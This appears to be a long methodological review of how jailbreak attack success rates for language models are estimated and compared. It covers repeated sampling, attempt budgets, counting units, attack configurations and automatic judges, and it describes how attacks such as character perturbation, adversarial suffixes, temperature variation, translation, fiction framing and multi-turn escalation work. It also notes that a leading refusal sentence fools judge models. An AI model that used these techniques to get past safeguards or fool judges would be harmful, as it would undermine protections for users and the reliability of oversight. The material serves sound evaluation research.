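Because goals vary in difficulty, an attack that does better on one try may not do better over fifteen. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini on 159 HarmBench goals. Adding text written by a specially trained model worked better on a single try, but randomly changing letters and capitals in the request was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the goals and the added text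 on 75%.

To predict such curves from small tests, Feng and colleagues assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, this gives

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The ratio of gamma functions is constant for a given attack, target and judge, so the share of goals still unbroken after $N$ tries shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, about 40% of the goals unbroken after $N$ tries are still unbroken after $10N$. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a close to zero chance of being broken on each try, so they stay unbroken for many tries.

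From 100 tries per goal, this method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each goal's observed rate into $1-(1-p_i)^K$ gave an average error of 12.0 points. This simpler method underestimates the rate because it assigns zero probability to any goal with no successes in 100 tries. A goal with a true success chance of 0.2% per try will usually show no success in 100 tries, but it has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

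### Comparisons with unequal numbers of tries

The figure of 392 tries comes from the main case study by Chouldechova and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, keeps the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings, such as temperature. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request that makes the model comply. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

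The two rates were calculated differently. For each request, Generation Exploitation produced eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient ran for 500 steps, and the judge assessed a single reply to the final string. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 therefore roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient's 0.31 estimates the chance that a single reply does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 tries as well, using the strings it produced during its run.

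They also repeated part of the experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting to see how the settings affected the results. The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try but gave others a small chance where they had almost none, so the average barely moved while repeated tries could succeed on more requests. Most of the method's apparent power therefore came from sampling random replies and counting a request as a success if any one of them succeeded.

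The other case study by Chouldechova and colleagues concerns a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, which gave each method about 50 tries per request but gave the baseline, the undisguised request, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, it succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may partly reflect differences in judging. Still, the elaborate methods had little or no demonstrated advantage over repeating the undisguised request 50 times.

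These models are old, so the numbers are no guide to current commercial ones. But a paper that counts the best of $K$ tries should still show that its attack beats $K$ plain repetitions of the request. *X-Teaming* usually allows up to 350 calls per goal, so the matching baseline would be up to 350 plain requests.

Success rates can sometimes be compared even when the attempt budgets differ. Anthropic points out that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 (2.0%). Extra attempts can only raise the rate for Opus 5, so the unequal budgets don't undermine Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 resisted the attacks better. That conclusion applies only to the collection of attacks tested.

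### Attempts that depend on one another

The formula $1-(1-p)^K$ applies when every try is an independent draw with the same chance of success, but in some tests the tries are nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the attack produced a single fixed message per goal and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred tries differed only through small irregularities in how the software processed requests in batches. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies per goal and dividing by the number of tries. A value near 1 means that the tries did vary.

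This matters for a common way of reusing stored data. If a tester has $M$ replies for a goal and $k$ of them are successes, the chance that a random selection of $N$ replies contains at least one success is exactly

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

With 100 stored replies, two successes and a budget of ten tries, the result is 19%. The calculation works for any stored replies, but it estimates an attacker's chance of success in ten tries only if the replies came from separate attempts.

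Adaptive attackers also violate the assumption, because each reply they read changes the chance that their next message succeeds. In the GPT-Red experiment, the advantage of this learning grew with the budget, so a formula fitted to the first few attempts would underestimate how often such an attacker succeeds.

Turns within a conversation are even less like independent tries. The opening message of a gradual attack such as Crescendo isn't meant to succeed. For two of the models that Jain and colleagues tested, the ASR after one turn was 0%, so the formula would predict 0% after any number of turns. By the fifteenth turn, the actual ASR was 7.9% for one and 9.5% for the other.

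The formula can still apply to whole rollouts on one goal if each starts fresh and the attacker carries nothing over from earlier ones. If a program uses past failures to choose its strategy when it restarts, the rollouts are not independent either.

One alternative comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, treat the number of strategies an attacker needs for its first success as a random quantity $S$. The discovery curve, $\text{Dis}(K) = \Pr(S \le K)$, is the share of goals broken within $K$ strategies. The hazard, $h(j) = \Pr(S = j \mid S \ge j)$, is the chance that strategy $j$ succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. By the ordinary rules of probability,

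$$\text{Dis}(K) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(1-h(j)\bigr).$$

This formula reduces to the earlier one if the hazard is always $p$, but it doesn't assume that rollouts are independent. An attacker that learns raises the hazard. The hazard for a whole benchmark also tends to fall across rollouts, because the easy goals drop out first. In the earlier example, where half the goals have a 10% chance and half have none, the hazard is 5% on the first rollout and only 2.8% on the tenth, although no individual goal has become harder. So a falling curve doesn't prove that the attacker has run out of ideas. When Talokar and colleagues compare conditions such as the language of the attack, they let each goal have its own underlying hazard, so that differences in difficulty between goals don't distort the comparison.

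They also propose a single figure, the sum of $\text{Dis}(j)$ over all strategies up to the limit, which separates fast attacks from slow ones. Suppose two attacks both succeed on 60% of goals within ten strategies, one entirely with its first strategy and the other only with its tenth. Their sums are 6 and 0.6.

### Counting messages, rollouts or goals

Even with a fixed set of transcripts, the rate depends on what the tester counts. In an invented test, an attacker pursues four goals against each of two targets, X and Y, with five rollouts per goal and at most ten messages per rollout. A rollout ends as soon as the attacker achieves the goal. Against X, the attacker achieves one goal in all five rollouts, always at the second message, and another goal in one rollout, at the eighth message. Against Y, the attacker achieves three goals in one rollout each, always at the sixth message.

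| Unit | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker messages | 6 of 158 (3.8%) | 3 of 188 (1.6%) |
| Rollouts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Goals | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Target X looks twice as vulnerable as target Y when successes are counted per rollout, but Y looks worse when they are counted per goal. Both descriptions are accurate. The rate per rollout helps estimate how often attacks of this type will succeed across many users. The rate per goal shows how many of the listed goals a persistent attacker could achieve, but it can't be interpreted without the number of rollouts, since it can rise but never fall as the tester adds more. The rate per message is the hardest to interpret in a multi-turn test, because many messages only prepare for later ones.

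In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, two settings had similar success rates per attempt but very different rates per scenario. An adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding scenarios and 0.54% in scenarios where the model operates a computer. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while all the computer-use successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, came from one scenario of 14. A developer would respond differently to one serious weakness than to many small ones.

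Whether a safeguard appears to help can depend on the unit. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt in the coding test was lower with an extra filter (0.41%) than without it (0.45%), but the number of scenarios with at least one success was higher (11 rather than 8). With so few successes, chance could explain a difference of that size.

An "attempt" can also mean different amounts of work within one table. Franco divides confirmed successes by attempts. For an attack that searches through many versions of a message, each whole search counts as one attempt, and the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 8.5%. For an attack that uses six fixed ways of disguising a message, each disguised message counts as an attempt, so the same 7,826 goals give 46,956 attempts, and the rate was 0.17%. Those 80 successes could represent up to 80 different goals, or 1.0% of the list.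 The search still succeeds on far more goals, but the published percentages overstate the difference per goal.

Leaving out unanswered prompts changes the result again. The search attack succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Among answered prompts, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. The gap narrows because Fable 5 failed to reply much more often. The rate over all attempts is the better estimate of how often an attacker succeeds, since a missing reply also stops the attack. The rate among answered prompts helps explain why the models differ, but it compares them on different sets of prompts.

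Stopping at the first success can make the pooled success rate per rollout too low when some goals are harder than others. Suppose half the goals always succeed and half never do, and the tester allows ten rollouts per goal but moves on after a success. The average chance of success per rollout is 50% across goals. But each easy goal contributes one rollout and each impossible goal ten, so the pooled records show one success per 11 rollouts, or 9%. Early stopping doesn't change the share of goals with at least one success, which is still 50%.

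Talokar and colleagues used 176 prompts, made up of 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways. Results for different wordings of the same task are likely to be similar, so the 176 prompts provide less information than 176 unrelated tasks would.

### Publishing the whole range of configurations

Most attacks have settings, and a headline ASR usually belongs to one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that papers publish the rate for every configuration they tested, along with two summaries. Union coverage is the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeded:

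$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of configurations, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the goals that configuration $v$ broke and $\mathcal{P}$ all the goals in the test. The variant sensitivity measure is the gap between the best and the mean rate, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one works.

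Maple and colleagues ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench goals. The first was PAIR, with three sets of instructions for the attacker model and up to three rounds. The second was a cipher attack with 36 combinations of settings.

| Attack | Target | Best configuration | Union coverage | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 19 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 18 |
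| Cipher | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 19 |
| Cipher | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 33 |
| Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 26 |

Maple and colleagues argue that a real attacker can switch configurations when one fails, so a defender who prepares only for the strongest will miss goals that others can reach. They are replying to the objection that the best case is what matters, because an attacker will use whatever works best. They accept that the best rate correctly summarizes the strongest single configuration. Their argument is a good one for estimating exposure to a persistent attacker.

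However, union coverage gives the attacker more tries than the best single configuration does, so the differences of 18 to 33 points mix the benefit of variety with the benefit of repetition. With PAIR at three rounds on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of goals. If each set's successes had been independent of the others', the union would have been about 93%, above the observed 88%. The figures are therefore no evidence that each set of instructions is suited to particular goals. Running the best set three times might have closed much of the gap, but Maple and colleagues do not report that baseline.

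The variant sensitivity measure depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. For the cipher attack on Mistral-7B it is 0.80, because most of the 36 combinations hardly worked. Among the six most successful combinations, it is only 0.19. Those six left all 26 letters unchanged, which amounts to using no cipher. A full table of results lets readers see this, which may be the strongest reason to publish one. The evidence so far covers only small open models, because Maple and colleagues judged that running every variant on leading commercial models would cost too much.

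### When one failure is enough

Much red-teaming does not need an estimand, because a team may only want to show that a failure exists or to find new types of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their argument does not apply to such work in the same way. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon in one conversation, its developer has something to fix, whatever the success rate and however unusual the attacker's settings. The goals can be arbitrary and the budget unlimited, but the success criterion still matters because a reply that only looks harmful does not demonstrate a failure.

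This defence applies only to individual findings. It doesn't support a claim that one model is safer than another, or that an update has reduced the risk, because both claims concern how often failures occur. A search that finds no failures also can't show that none exist. After 100 independent rollouts on a goal without a success, a tester can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3% per rollout. At a 3% rate, ten further rollouts would include at least one success about a quarter of the time, and an attacker that learns from failed attempts could do better.

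## How a response is judged a success

A test can produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so most testers use an automatic judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge's mistakes can raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR), or change which of two models looks safer.

### Kinds of judge

| Judge | How it decides | What it tends to miss in a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
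| Refusal keywords | Counts a success if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | Replies that neither refuse nor help; harmful content that follows an apology |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled examples marks the reply harmful or harmless | Harm that depends on earlier messages, since it usually sees one request and one reply |
| Model judge with a written scale | A general-purpose model follows scoring instructions | Harm delivered in portions, each of which scores low |
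| Panel | Several models vote, or the tester takes their median score | Errors that the members share |
| Checklist | A model answers yes-or-no questions about the reply | Answers that meet one item in one reply and another item in the next |
| Exact check | A program searches for a secret that the testers planted | A secret revealed in pieces or in altered form |
| Human expert | A qualified person reads the reply | Anything outside the extract that the person has time to read |

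An exact check leaves little room for dispute, but it works only if the testers can plant what the attacker is looking for, such as a discount code hidden in a chatbot's instructions. Testers can't plant a string that would appear in every usable set of weapon instructions, so tests of that kind of harm need a judge that interprets text.

Keyword lists can understate an attack's success as well as overstate it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a persuasion attack with a success rate of 0% on every model when scored by keywords, but up to 43% on GPT models when scored by a more careful judge.

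Model judges may refuse to read harmful material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore runs the scoring methods it compares on a model without trained refusals, except for one method that has its own classifier. It also counts partly successful attacks as successes, which raises the attack success rate even if the judges make no mistakes.

Human labellers also need a definition of success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), they scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted any score of 3 or higher as harmful. This included partial answers, and incorrect ones if the target model had tried to comply. An expert judging whether the instructions would work could reject many of these replies.

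### The same replies, different rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges on 596 replies from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) that follows from these figures.

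| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier labeled too many replies harmful, and the three general-purpose models missed many harmful ones. All three were small open models given one untuned set of instructions, so the study is weak evidence of how well a current commercial model would judge. HarmBench's makers also built this set of replies to check the classifier, which gave it an advantage.

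Gao then added only a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies that each judge had correctly identified. The model judges reversed 39 to 88% of their verdicts, and the classifier reversed 0.4%. Such a model judge would therefore overrate the safety of a target that refuses in its first sentence and complies in its second. One of Gao's two human annotators made the same mistake on two replies. However, with access to the classifier's internal weights, Gao could compute a short string of characters that reversed its verdict on 21 of 30 harmful replies.

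Stronger judges also disagree. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gave possible successes to five commercial and open models from different companies and counted a reply as a success only if at least four judged it harmful. Over 6,840 attempts, four of the judges rated 58 to 67% of replies harmful, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful. For the other 80%, all four of the remaining judges had to agree, which is stricter than "four out of five" suggests. The votes alone don't show whether Gemini was too lenient or the others too harsh.

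Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how such disagreement affects a ranking of attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) on 50 requests from AdvBench, which gave 150 results per attack. They scored the results with refusal keywords, with a trained classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's written instructions. The table shows five of the eight attacks.

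| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, the translation attack ranks first by the keyword rule and last by the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts them as successes. The classifier found no successes for the fiction attack, where the model judge found 56, so it isn't simply a stricter keyword rule or a looser model judge.

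Only the translated replies clearly show which judge was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the model judge against human labels, and the same Qwen3 model also helped run two of the attacks. When an attack produced several replies, each scoring method used a different rule to choose among them, so some of the differences may come from that choice. The ranking of the targets varied less across the three methods than the ranking of the attacks, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable under all three.

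The number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. Against Vicuna, rewriting beat the fiction attack by 64% to 32% under the original settings. When both attacks could collect at most five replies per request, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. That change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

### One reply or the whole conversation

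All these comparisons concern single replies, but in a long conversation the tester must also decide how much of the conversation the judge reads. Suppose the shop chatbot gives the first half of the discount code in its third reply and the second half in its sixth. Searching each reply for the code finds nothing, although the attacker now has all of it. A judge that scores replies separately can likewise miss instructions spread over several of them.

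*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores replies on a written scale from −3 to 3 and reserves −2 for a reply that contains no harmful vocabulary but conveys harmful content in the context of the full conversation. It also treats a reply as harmless if it corrects dangerous advice from an earlier turn. That is sensible for scoring the reply, but a jailbreak test that scored only the last turn this way would miss that the attacker had already received the advice.

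A judge that has seen a model behave well or badly in earlier turns may let that influence its verdict on the next. To avoid this, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which studies conversations with vulnerable users, gives its judge a description of the user's situation and one exchange at a time. The paper notes that this method misses how replies build on one another. That seems more serious for jailbreaks, because a gradual attack such as Crescendo works by building on earlier replies. A tester could use both methods, scoring each reply alone and then the whole transcript.

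Few studies compare judges' verdicts on multi-turn conversations with human verdicts. *MultiBreak* (2026) did so for five targets and found especially low agreement between people and its GPT judge on two of them, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer safety models judging the same two targets gave ASRs about 30% apart. Partial answers are one likely reason, since Zhang and colleagues found that judges differ on how much partial progress counts as success.

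### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look worse. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. A fraction $a$ of replies are real successes, and the judge marks TPR of them. The remaining $1-a$ are failures, and it marks FPR of those. The expected result is therefore

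$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. For 100 replies from each target, the counts are:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge marks | 38 of 50 (TPR 0.76) | 45 of 50 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failures that the judge marks | 8 of 50 (FPR 0.16) | 15 of 50 (FPR 0.30) |
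| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. On A, the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports, and on B it does the reverse. When the true success rate is 50%, a judge with 80% accuracy could report anything from 30%, if all its errors were misses, to 70%, if all were false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues also point to published results in which the choice of judge changed which of two commercial models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% on Claude Haiku and 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same work, the researchers noticed that both judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful, an error the researchers rarely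 saw with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack.

False positives matter most when the target rarely complies. If it never complies ($a = 0$), the measured ASR equals the judge's false-positive rate (FPR). For a target with a true rate of 2% and a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the measured ASR is $0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98$, or 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false.

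A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed, so it suits a classifier with high recall and not the small model judges. Precision also falls when real successes are rare, so Gao recommends measuring it on a human-labelled sample of the replies being scored. In Gao's set, where 45% of replies were harmful, HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835 and an FPR of about 0.16. With the same error rates, a target with a true ASR of 5% would score 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 17%.

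Error rates from one test may not apply to another either. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under several attacks and compared them with the verdicts of four safety judges, including HarmBench's classifier and LlamaGuard-3. Accuracy varied with the attack, the target and the topic, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. This test was harder than ordinary use because the researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore describes accuracy on disputed replies, which determine the ASR when an attack seldom succeeds.

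### How retries multiply false positives

The formula for repeated tries also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a target resists completely and the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of its replies, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ replies is $1-(1-f)^K$. For $f = 0.02$ and $K = 50$, this is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, so the attacker would appear to have achieved about 64% of the goals. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example in which a 1% error rate over 50 tries produces a false success on 39.5% of goals. At 350 calls, the usual ceiling for *X-Teaming*, a 2% error rate would produce a false success on almost every goal.

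Real errors are probably not independent. A judge may repeatedly misread one style of reply but never another, which would concentrate the false successes on fewer goals than the formula predicts. An attack that uses the judge's score to choose its next message may also produce more false successes by moving towards replies that the judge misreads. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish this from simple repetition, in which an attack collects false successes only because it makes so many attempts. They found that one method, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited disproportionately from judge errors.

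Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. With one reply per request, none of the three scoring methods had found any successes. With 100, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. After reading the replies informally, they put the rate at about 42%. Repetition had therefore produced real successes, but by that reading more than half of those counted by keywords were false. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

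Among other remedies, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for a goal. In the example with 50 tries and a 2% error rate, requiring two flagged replies lowers the share of false successes from 64% to 26%, and requiring three lowers it to 8%. However, a stricter rule also discards goals on which the target really did fail, but only once.

### A small test with three commercial judges

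ADVERSA, which Owiredu-Ashley published in March 2026, measured agreement between judges as well as attack success. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both the targets and the panel of judges. An attacker model pursued five goals against each target, with one conversation of up to ten turns per goal, for a total of 15 conversations. The judges scored every reply from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, a complete and usable answer. A 3 meant general content without enough detail to act on. An attack counted as a success if the median score was 4 or more.

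The attacker succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations (26.7%). Three succeeded in the first turn and the fourth in the second, after the attacker reworded a refused request. Only the fourth made use of a reply from the model, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether persistence helps an attacker.

Four successes in 15 conversations give a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 11% to 52% for the true success rate. This range accounts for chance variation but not for judge error or the choice of goals. The attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude and in one of five with each of the other two models. The intervals are about 12% to 77% for Claude and 4% to 62% for the others, so the test can't rank the models.

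Any two of the three judges gave exactly the same score in 41 to 60% of the 112 scored turns, depending on the pair. In the conference version of the paper, Owiredu-Ashley contrasts this with agreement above 70% in studies of ordinary instruction-following. But most of the disagreement was between a score of 1 (a flat refusal) and a score of 2 (a softer one), which both count as failures. All three judges agreed on all four successes. The low agreement therefore shows that the scale is hard to apply at its lower end, and gives much less reason to doubt the 26.7% success rate. For a few replies, though, one judge gave a score that would have changed the verdict if that judge had worked alone.

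It is unclear how much of the conversation the judges read. According to the preprint, they saw only the current reply, but according to the conference version, they saw the full conversation. The difference could change the verdict on any reply that completes an earlier one.

Scores in the failed conversations settled at 1 or 2 by turns six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets had detected a persistent attack and become more resistant to it. Attacker drift, which Owiredu-Ashley had already seen in the longer trial runs, could also explain the low scores. A judge that scores only the target's replies can't distinguish a target that resists better from an attacker that asks for less.

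### Juries and checklists

*AMT-X*, a July 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues, aims to make the verdict more informative by replacing the single judge with three models from different families. A Grader breaks the reply into separate claims and fills in a checklist, a Critic challenges the Grader's answers, and a Defender argues back. After two rounds, a majority vote settles each checklist item.

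The three critical items are that the reply is complete and structured, contains real values instead of placeholders, and includes specific steps or quantities that a person could follow. A reply that meets at least one counts toward the lenient success rate, while the strict rate requires all three. Shen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on seven goals, and ran the whole test three times. The lenient rate was between 97.6% and 100%, and the strict rate was between 66.7% and 78.6%. Up to a third of all attacks therefore counted as successes under the lenient rate even though the reply lacked something an attacker would need.

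The checklist shows that gap, but it can't correct for a jury that answers its items wrongly. Shen and colleagues compared the jury with human labels on only 34 replies. It caught 19 of the 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged five of the 14 harmless ones, or about 36%. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. If it were 36% and the errors were independent, the jury would wrongly flag at least one of three harmless replies nearly three quarters of the time. The jury didn't flag everything, however, and the lenient rate was 28.6% when Shen and colleagues stopped attacks after the first two of five phases.

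The jury also guided the attacker, which could adjust its messages to what the jury rewarded. Shen and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. Gemma 3 12B was both a target and the Grader. Using a separate judge for the final score would remove both problems, but they leave that to later work.

### Checking whether the answer would work

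A reply can be complete and specific but still wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a judge that checks the content against outside evidence. The judge divides the reply into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It then shuffles the steps, works out which must come before others, and compares the result with the order in the reply. A model combines these findings into a score from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.25 counts as a success.

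Wu and colleagues tested their new judge on 154 replies from an experiment in which models had answered harmful requests with deliberately faulty information instead of refusing. The judge classified 42.2% of the replies as successes. Five other methods, using the same underlying model, classified between 57.1% and 95.5% as successes, and StrongREJECT's instructions produced the highest figure. Nobody had verified that all 154 replies were wrong, so 42.2% may overstate the new judge's error rate.

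On 262 replies with ordinary human labels, the new judge did about as well as StrongREJECT's instructions. It caught 97.4% of the successes, and 85.7% of its positive verdicts were right, compared with 100% and 84.7% for StrongREJECT. Its main advantage is therefore in recognising faulty answers. Its results also depend on the choice of model. Switching the search service changed the 42.2% figure by less than a percentage point, but switching both the service and the underlying model lowered it to 18.2%.

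They then applied the judge to replies that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Each sample held 49 to 77 replies, all containing several sequential steps. The judge rejected 51.0% of the sample from JailbreakBench, 34.7% from WildGuardMix and 22.1% from GPTFuzz, but none of the 77 replies from JailbreakQR. These figures measure disagreement with the original labels, since no independent expert decided which verdict was right.

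The disagreement matters more under some success criteria than others. For requests such as weapon synthesis, a developer may want the target to refuse outright, so even a wrong answer is a safeguard failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge would understate the risk in such tasks, and suggest counting any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. They also found that vague instructions could count as successes, because the judge mainly checks what a reply contains, not what it omits.

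The method costs about $200 per 1,000 replies and assesses each one separately. Wu and colleagues have not tested it on conversations in which the attacker assembles a working procedure from several partial answers.

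## Controlled experiments on turns, budgets and attacker components

A larger budget or a more lenient judge can raise an attack success rate (ASR) even if the attack and the target stay the same. To find out how much these factors contribute to the published differences between multi-turn attacks, Zhang and colleagues ran five well-known attacks in their modular benchmark, MT-JailBench. They varied the budget, then the judge, then single components of the attacks.

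The goals were 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, and the main targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attack messages, GPT-4o was the judge, and conversations had at most five turns. Newer models have superseded all four targets, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The goals also all come from one list, so the attacks might rank differently on other kinds of request.

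### Fifty interactions or ten

Under the larger budget, each attack had up to 50 interactions with the target per goal, with settings based on its original paper. Under the smaller budget, it had at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives the results for GPT-5, first with each attack's usual judge, then with a stricter rule that three judges must all accept the reply.

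| Attack | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 | Three judges, 50 | Three judges, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

When scored by its own judge, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, or about 56 fewer goals achieved. ActorBreaker succeeded less than half as often on each of the four targets. Crescendo's success rate stayed near 24% on GPT-5. On GPT-4o, it was 5 points higher with the smaller budget, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

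Zhang and colleagues conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently, but their version could hardly have used a larger budget, since it retried only after a refusal and never restarted. The original Crescendo program normally makes ten runs per goal. *X-Teaming* had ten strategies under the larger budget and one under the smaller, and ActorBreaker had five and one. The drop in both methods' rates therefore reflects the loss of restarts as well as the lower cap on interactions.

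Extra turns also help attackers against newer models. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran *X-Teaming* for five turns on the same number of HarmBench goals, then gave the unsuccessful attacks five more turns. The ASR rose from 13.8% to 22.0% against GPT-5.6 Luna and from 46.5% to 54.7% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ActorBreaker, the rate against Gemini rose from 26.4% to 46.5%. A five-turn test of these models would therefore have missed many attacks that succeed within ten turns.

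### One judge or three

Changing the judge had an even larger effect on some attacks. Under the larger budget, Foot-in-the-Door achieved 86.8% of the goals on GPT-4o according to its own judge, but only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Chain of Attack fell from 92.5% to 49.1%. The other three attacks lost between 9 and 21 percentage points on GPT-4o.

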